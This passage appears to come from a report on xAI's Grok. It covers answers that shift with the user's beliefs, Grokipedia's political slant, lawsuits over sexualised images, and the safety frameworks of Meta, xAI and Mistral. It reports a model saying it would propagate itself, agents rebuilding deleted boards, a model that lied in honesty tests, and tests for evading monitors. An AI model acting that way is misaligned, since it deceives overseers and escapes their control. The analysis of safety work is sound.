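Grok 4.20 barely improved on another of Grok 4's weaknesses, which is that its answers change with the user's stated beliefs. xAI took real questions from users and wrote two versions of each, giving the user opposing beliefs. To a question about UFO sightings, for example, it added either that the user believed in aliens or that the user did not. Grok 4's answers differed substantially in 36% of the pairs, and Grok 4.20's in 35%. Some of the differences may have been harmless changes of tone, but a purely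 truth-seeking model would not change the substance of its answer to match the user's beliefs.

### Political slant and Grokipedia

xAI's own figures suggest that Grok has more trouble with controversial subjects than with simple facts. In July 2026 xAI reported an "epistemic bias" rate of 20.4% for Grok 4.5. The company had asked the same questions with opposite framings and checked whether Grok's answers favoured one side or gave opinions where it should have stayed neutral. It did not say which side they favoured, and it gave no results for competitors. The test does not appear in the report on Grok 4.6.

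Outsiders have been able to study Grok's slant in more detail since 27 October 2025, when xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. The two cover many of the same subjects, so researchers can compare their articles.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a language model estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of Democrats' did. For example, both biographies of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, mentioned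 that he had signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia's introduced this fact by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

Most of the difference between the parties came from the politicians' own ideology. For 1,022 of them, the researchers had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the difference in lean between the two encyclopedias was about

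0.067 + 0.227*x*,

where *x* is the politician's score. A conservative at 0.5 gets a shift of 0.18 to the right, a liberal at −0.5 gets one of 0.05 to the left, and the shift is zero at about −0.3. So Grokipedia makes conservatives sound more conservative and the most liberal politicians more liberal, with a small extra push to the right for everyone.

Koch and Posztos also tested for favouritism by comparing 27 Republicans whose races Musk's political organisation had spent at least $100,000 on with 31 others in similarly competitive races. The average shifts were 0.172 and 0.156, a difference that could be due to chance, which counts in xAI's favour. Their main finding may also have a more innocent explanation, because the language model they used cannot distinguish an author who describes a politician's views from one who shares them. They did not test whether other companies' models would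 write biographies the same way.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) used four models to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia was more favorable than Wikipedia to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but less favorable to those with socially liberal views. Grok, one of the four judges, was closer to Wikipedia than to Grokipedia, which it had written.

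Researchers disagree about Grokipedia's sources. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the first full comparison with Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia cited twice as many sources per article and relied more on academic and government ones. But a smaller share of its sources were reliable, and it cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), by contrast, found a smaller share of academic sources on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, both in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and in 200 pairs on important topics added in September 2026. In the second group, Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 88% of the pairs. Grokipedia also cited fewer sources per thousand words, because its articles are so long. The studies covered different articles at different times, which may explain the disagreement.

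Triedman and Mantzarlis partly used ratings by Wikipedia's editors to decide which sources were reliable. Those ratings may well be good, but a supporter of Grokipedia could object that they came from one of the two encyclopedias being compared. Any study of this kind has to rely on somebody's judgement about what counts as neutral or reliable.

Errors in Grokipedia can also spread. According to earlier research that Koch and Posztos cite, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, and around April xAI stopped reviewing the corrections that users suggest. If other companies train on text that repeats Grokipedia's claims, their models could learn the same mistakes.

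### Who decides what is true

Grok's failures and good scores provide very little evidence for or against Musk's argument that a curious superintelligence would keep humanity alive because people are interesting. xAI trains Grok to be useful to customers, who can stop using it, and nobody has trained it to value understanding the universe above everything else.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the safety testing for Grok 4.20. When xAI asked the model what it would do without duties or constraints, it answered that it would like to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. A model can pick up such an answer from science fiction, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do. But the answer fits the views of Musk's critics at least as well as his own, because an AI could want both to explore the universe and to copy itself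 without permission.

Grok's record is much more informative about whether a company can ask a model to seek the truth without deciding whose judgement counts. A company can nearly do this on many questions. For example, a tester can open a file to check whether Grok has fixed it as it said, and historians of every political party will agree that Grok is wrong if it names the wrong year for a battle.

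In February 2026, Musk praised Grok 4.20 as the only AI that did not equivocate when users asked whether America was on stolen land. Grok answered "No", while some other models called the question complex, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. An xAI spokesperson said the goal was "maximum truth" and that the "woke mind virus" had damaged every other major model.

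The answer depends on what "stolen" means and which land the user has in mind. The United States bought some of its territory from Native American nations and took other parts by force or by breaking treaties. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills of South Dakota. A one-word "No" leaves all of this out, so the longer answers that Musk dismissed were probably more accurate. If xAI's graders reward a flat answer because it sounds brave, they are rewarding a style and a political position.

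OpenAI and Anthropic have this problem too. When either company trains a model to call the question complex, its staff have made a judgement, and Musk is right that users should be suspicious of it. But Grok has the same problem, although Musk presents it as a way out. xAI could reduce his influence by publishing its grading rules and having people with opposing politics agree on them. It could also let outsiders repeat its bias test on each new model. People would still decide what counts as a fair answer, but users would know who those people were.

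### Sexualised images and the lawsuits

An AI can also do serious harm without misinforming anyone. In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools for creating and editing images. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reported that by January people were using the tools to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women, and that researchers warned some of the images appeared to show children. A New York Times count, cited by the North Carolina Department of Justice, found that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them, or about 200,000 a day, were sexualised images of women.

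These pictures are false in the sense that the women never posed for them, but they do harm even when nobody is fooled. On X, other users could often see the request and knew that the picture was fake, and it humiliated the woman anyway. A genuine private photograph, posted without her consent, could hurt her just as badly. To protect her, Grok has to refuse the request, and the goal of finding out what is true gives it no reason to refuse.

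Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI responded by limiting image tools to paying users, which Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable". On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such material (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to the company. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reported on a private lawsuit alleging that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, had not used standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data.

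Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia used xAI's published prompts as evidence. According to its lawsuit, the prompts instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Rankin quotes the company as replying that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

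New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint against Musk personally and his companies (Willis, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, 2026). Its central allegation is that Grok produced child sexual abuse material "depicting real children living in the State" (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero" (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act, the companies' profits from the conduct, and an order to end it. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

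xAI's safety tests do not answer them. The company reported in July and again in August that Grok complied with none of the requests in its child-safety tests, but it was testing models that produce text, and the lawsuits are about images. New Mexico also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making this material. If the state proves that, xAI had accurate information about the danger and did not act on it in time.

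## Risk language in speeches, company frameworks and lobbying

The honesty and refusal tests that xAI runs on Grok follow from its safety framework, a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Of the three companies, Meta has the most detailed plan for AI escaping human control, xAI calls such scenarios speculative, and Mistral has published no framework. These positions don't match their leaders' speeches, in which xAI's Musk talks about this risk the most, while Meta's Zuckerberg and Mistral's Mensch barely mention it.

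### Why the companies write frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, signed voluntary safety commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce them.

Meta (2025) met the deadline with its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February. xAI (2025) had only a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, and left the choice of tests and thresholds for misuse to a later version. It promised to finish within three months but took until 20 August. Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Nor is Mistral among the twelve developers listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by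 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The European Union's AI Act then made some of this compulsory. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations have duties on transparency and copyright, and those who use more than 10²⁵ must also manage "systemic risks". Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token, so the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA took about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10²³, operations. That is about one-eighteenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

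Because the Act is vague about how to manage these risks, the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Mistral signed the whole Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

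*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that the code's signatories must manage by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Mistral signed the code and so formally agreed to manage these risks, including one that its chief executive calls science fiction.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and lets the state fine those that break the rules. xAI dated a new version of its framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect.

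| | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | The four risks in the EU Code |
| Threshold | The model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | Answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, or lies in half of the honesty tests | The risk is no longer "acceptable" |
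| Main tests | Hacking challenges, refusals, long tasks, evading monitors | Restricted questions, honesty under pressure | Benchmarks and trials in closed test environments, mostly unnamed |
| Consequence | Meta goes ahead only with safeguards that lower the risk | xAI should not release the model | xAI should not go ahead |
| Loss of control | Covered in detail | Covered, but called speculative | Covered, but called speculative |

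### What Meta tests for

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document in April 2026, lists eight catastrophic outcomes. One is a cyberattack that kills many people or causes huge financial losses. Another is a small group with little skill making a known chemical or biological weapon. Two concern loss of control, in which Meta could no longer judge a system's safety before deployment or monitor it afterwards.

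Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, devastating and impossible without general-purpose AI, and if its effects would be immediate or irreversible. Meta handles slower harms through other processes. The eight outcomes in the framework do not include the danger Zuckerberg talks about most, which is a few people or companies gaining too much power through AI.

Meta rates each model's risk before it adds safeguards. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the outcomes. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would be essential to a catastrophe that no safeguard could prevent.

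For hacking, Meta starts with simple puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and sets harder tests. The first test is sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it within ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Confirming the rating might require the model to get through a simulated company network without setting off the usual defences.

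Meta's published standard for biology is less demanding. It sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous, but includes an example of adequate refusals, in which the model must respond safely to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. An attacker using those methods could therefore get help with up to 60% of the requests from a model that met the standard, though Meta may raise it for more capable models.

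The loss-of-control tests also have two stages. Meta first checks, for example, whether a model can reliably do programming jobs that take a professional two hours, or carry out a hidden task alongside the one it was given. If it can, Meta tests whether it can do a senior engineer's research or recognise a monitoring system and get past it undetected. These tests are relevant to what OpenAI's agents did in summer 2026, when they rebuilt message boards the company had deleted.

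The April version is stricter than its predecessor in some ways. A model now crosses the upper thresholds if it would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, rather than only if it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk and promised to publish a report with each major model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous".

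But Meta also weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. For a critical model, it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk one it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". More models should now cross the thresholds, but no threshold rules out developing or releasing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the risk of extinction more seriously than Meta does, but the Future of Life Institute found that they had also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

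If Meta followed the framework strictly, it would still have to limit open releases more than Zuckerberg's speeches suggest. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and for open weights it must assume that attackers will retrain the model. Since retraining removes most safeguards cheaply, Meta could hardly publish the weights of any model rated high-risk for biological weapons.

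### xAI's two numbers

xAI (2025) set two numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with SecureBio. It must also lie in fewer than half of the cases in the honesty test MASK.

The limit of 1 in 20 measures how often Grok's safeguards fail, not how much an answer would help someone build a weapon. A failure rate this low may still not stop a patient attacker. If a model just meets the limit, each attempt is independent, and nobody blocks the user, someone who asks a restricted question 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of getting an answer. Someone who needs answers to ten such questions, and asks each one 50 times, has about a 45% chance of getting all ten. Real refusals are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will probably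 refuse it again, and xAI also runs filters that check conversations for these subjects.

The honesty limit is very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. Meta's example standard, a score of at least 40% on MASK, appears looser still because it would allow dishonest answers in up to 60% of cases. However, it applies only to models that have reached certain capabilities and is one factor among several. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That goes a little too far, because overseers need an AI to report honestly on what it has done, but a model that tells the truth in a press statement might still disable a monitor.

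xAI did not keep even to this limit. In the month it published the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied in well over half of the cases.

xAI (2025) kept both numbers in the December version. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has neither. xAI now promises to develop and release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which sounds firmer, but outsiders cannot tell where the limit is. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance, though they may publish only summaries of their frameworks. xAI may therefore have given European regulators numbers that it has not published. The December version may also still apply in California.

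xAI's view of hacking changed more usefully. In 2025 it relied on ordinary refusals because its models were worse hackers than human professionals. By June 2026, xAI accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it described specific training, filters and monitoring against this.

In all three versions, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It also mentions "speculation" that a superintelligence "hypothetically might escape" and cause havoc. Musk has said publicly that such an AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity.

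### What Mistral has published

Mistral may have sent the EU a framework privately, but outsiders cannot check it against the Seoul promise. Its public rules are mostly for customers. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products for phishing, financial scams or deliberate misinformation. This fits Mensch's view that whoever uses a model is responsible for using it safely. But the Apache licence on several of Mistral's open models contains no such bans, so the policy offers little protection against someone who has downloaded one of those models.

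Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to "preventative and proactive principles" in developing and maintaining its models. Mistral thus accepts that a developer should prevent some harms before anyone builds an application, though Mensch seemed to deny this when he compared a model to a programming language. The same reasoning would apply to biological weapons.

### How outside reviewers graded them

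| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. They praised Meta's analysis of threats but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding", because no named person or body had to act when a model crossed one. Mistral came last. Anthropic ranked first but got only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, so poor grades were not confined to companies whose leaders dispute the risk of extinction.

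The Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mensch and Zuckerberg would be unlikely to accept that as a measure of good practice. Neither Mistral nor xAI answered the Institute's questions for 2026, so their low grades partly reflect missing information. The reviewers also used xAI's August 2025 framework, although a newer one existed.

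The grades for frameworks depend less on views about extinction risk, because anyone can check whether a company has published thresholds. The reviewers also reported that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial with its current flagship model to measure how much it helped people do harm. Meta and xAI are therefore setting limits on test scores without knowing how well those scores predict what a criminal could achieve.

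### Meta's board

Under Meta's April framework, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to deploy a model. The index's reviewers objected that the board had no power over this decision. In August, Meta announced that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them. Zuckerberg encouraged other laboratories to do the same and said an industry-wide version would help.

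This is an improvement, because the executives who want to launch a model will no longer set the standard alone. But Zuckerberg does not say whether the directors can stop a launch, whether they will publish their findings, or who will give them technical advice. The directors would also be under pressure to let a launch go ahead. In the same essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", so a director who asks for two more months of tests may be asking Meta to give up its whole lead.

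The directors also need to hear about problems. Meta promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation in its framework. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

### What they asked lawmakers for

Mistral tried to keep general models out of the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed covering these models with codes of conduct instead, which was close to Mistral's position. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, had argued publicly against strict rules. The final Act still included safety duties for the most powerful models. In July 2025, Mistral agreed to sign the Code, but the same month Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the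 Act for two years.

Meta and Musk took opposite sides on SB 1047, a Californian bill stricter than SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. It would also have let the state sue them over mass-casualty harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases, because developers could be liable for what other people did with their models. In August 2024, Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called it a tough decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

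Musk's support for the bill is some of the best evidence that he takes the risk seriously, since it would probably have covered xAI too. But the bill would also have burdened his rivals. In 2026 he was more cautious and did not accept all of Amodei's plan for a slowdown.

Meta has put much more money into politics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. That is a small sum for Meta but very large in state politics, where many legislative races cost well under a million dollars. In his August essay, Zuckerberg objected to any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month". Anthropic, a safety-minded company, also spent money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

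### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, LeCun, who was still at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting "regulatory capture". He argued that if people believed the warnings of extinction, governments would restrict open AI research, leading to a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

Hassabis rejected the accusation, and Hinton answered a similar one from the AI researcher Andrew Ng by saying that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Bengio, who works at a university, had also signed the extinction statement. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are hard to explain as a plan to protect a company, though they do not prove that the danger is real.

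The companies' responses to SB 1047 also count against the simplest version of LeCun's charge. If OpenAI had been warning about extinction to get burdensome rules, it should have welcomed the bill, but both OpenAI and Meta opposed it. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year, so those duties don't apply to the start-ups that LeCun wanted to protect.

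His worry is more convincing when applied to rules on open weights. A law that required developers to control every copy of a model would end open releases but would hardly affect a company that sells access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic could support such a law sincerely and still profit from it.

### Safety, alignment and catastrophe

Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". In its framework, Meta uses "safety" for more ordinary precautions, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it and monitoring what it does. None of these precautions depends on how many people have the model. When Meta (2023) described its safety work to the British government, it mentioned privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

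Musk says truth-seeking will make AI safe. But xAI's 2025 frameworks discuss truth-seeking tools in a single sentence, under "Public Understanding", about helping people deal with inaccurate or biased material. To guard against loss of control, xAI trains Grok to have "values conducive to controllability", such as obeying some instructions over others, without listing curiosity as a safeguard. This training is a sensible precaution, though it fits the obedient AI that Alexander wanted better than the curious one Musk describes.

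"Alignment" has two meanings at Meta. In the August essay, it means helping each person achieve their own goals, "not ours". In the framework, Meta worries about misalignment between a system's goals and those of the people evaluating it, and plans to publish a specification that includes accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. The two meanings can conflict, since a user's goal might require an agent to avoid its monitors, in which case Meta's control takes priority under the framework.

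The essay and the framework also differ on an AI that pursues its own goals. Zuckerberg thinks such an AI need not be harmful if people keep the balance of power. But a footnote to the framework is closer to what Meta's critics believe. In it, Meta assumes that if people lost control of an AI that stopped working as intended, "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize".

The companies and the law mean very different things by "catastrophic".

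| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" harm to humanity, with no number |
| xAI, June 2026 | The framework refers to "systemic" risks instead |

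SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people, and the death of everyone alive would be about 160 million times as large. Someone can therefore prepare for a catastrophe in the legal sense while regarding extinction as science fiction. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic follows the legal definition in one framework but in another uses the word to mean threats to human existence or to the whole global order.

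### Why the vocabulary overlaps

Legal duty explains much of the wording in the company frameworks. xAI used its own figure of 100 deaths in August 2025, adopted the figure of 50 from California's SB 53 in December, and had switched to the EU's four risks by the following June. Musk's opinion of AI did not change in step with those revisions. Meta also borrowed from SB 53, repeating its phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to describe machines harming people. The Seoul promise, not legal duty, explains Meta's first framework, which came out before SB 53 existed.

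Catastrophe and extinction are also different, so Meta's position on hacking and biological weapons is not inconsistent. Mensch could likewise publish a plan for preventing a deadly cyberattack without changing his mind about superintelligence. The distinction works less well for loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct or shut down AI and being unable to regain it. That comes close to the second half of the usual definition of existential risk.

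Reputation probably matters too. Meta announced its new framework on the day it launched Muse Spark, when it needed customers to trust a closed model. Mistral's incentives are mixed. Governments and hospitals might like to see a framework, but one that treated loss of control as a serious danger would be hard to reconcile with Mensch's complaint about "fear marketing".

Law and reputation do not seem enough to explain how much detail Meta gives about loss of control. SB 53 requires thresholds, but it does not require a company to test whether a model can carry out a hidden task while appearing to do another. Some of the people who wrote the framework probably take the danger more seriously than Zuckerberg does in his essay. Wang, who oversees the framework, said in November that he could hardly imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement. If Congress overrode California's law,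 Meta would be free to drop those tests, and whether it did would make it clearer how much of the framework the company believes in.
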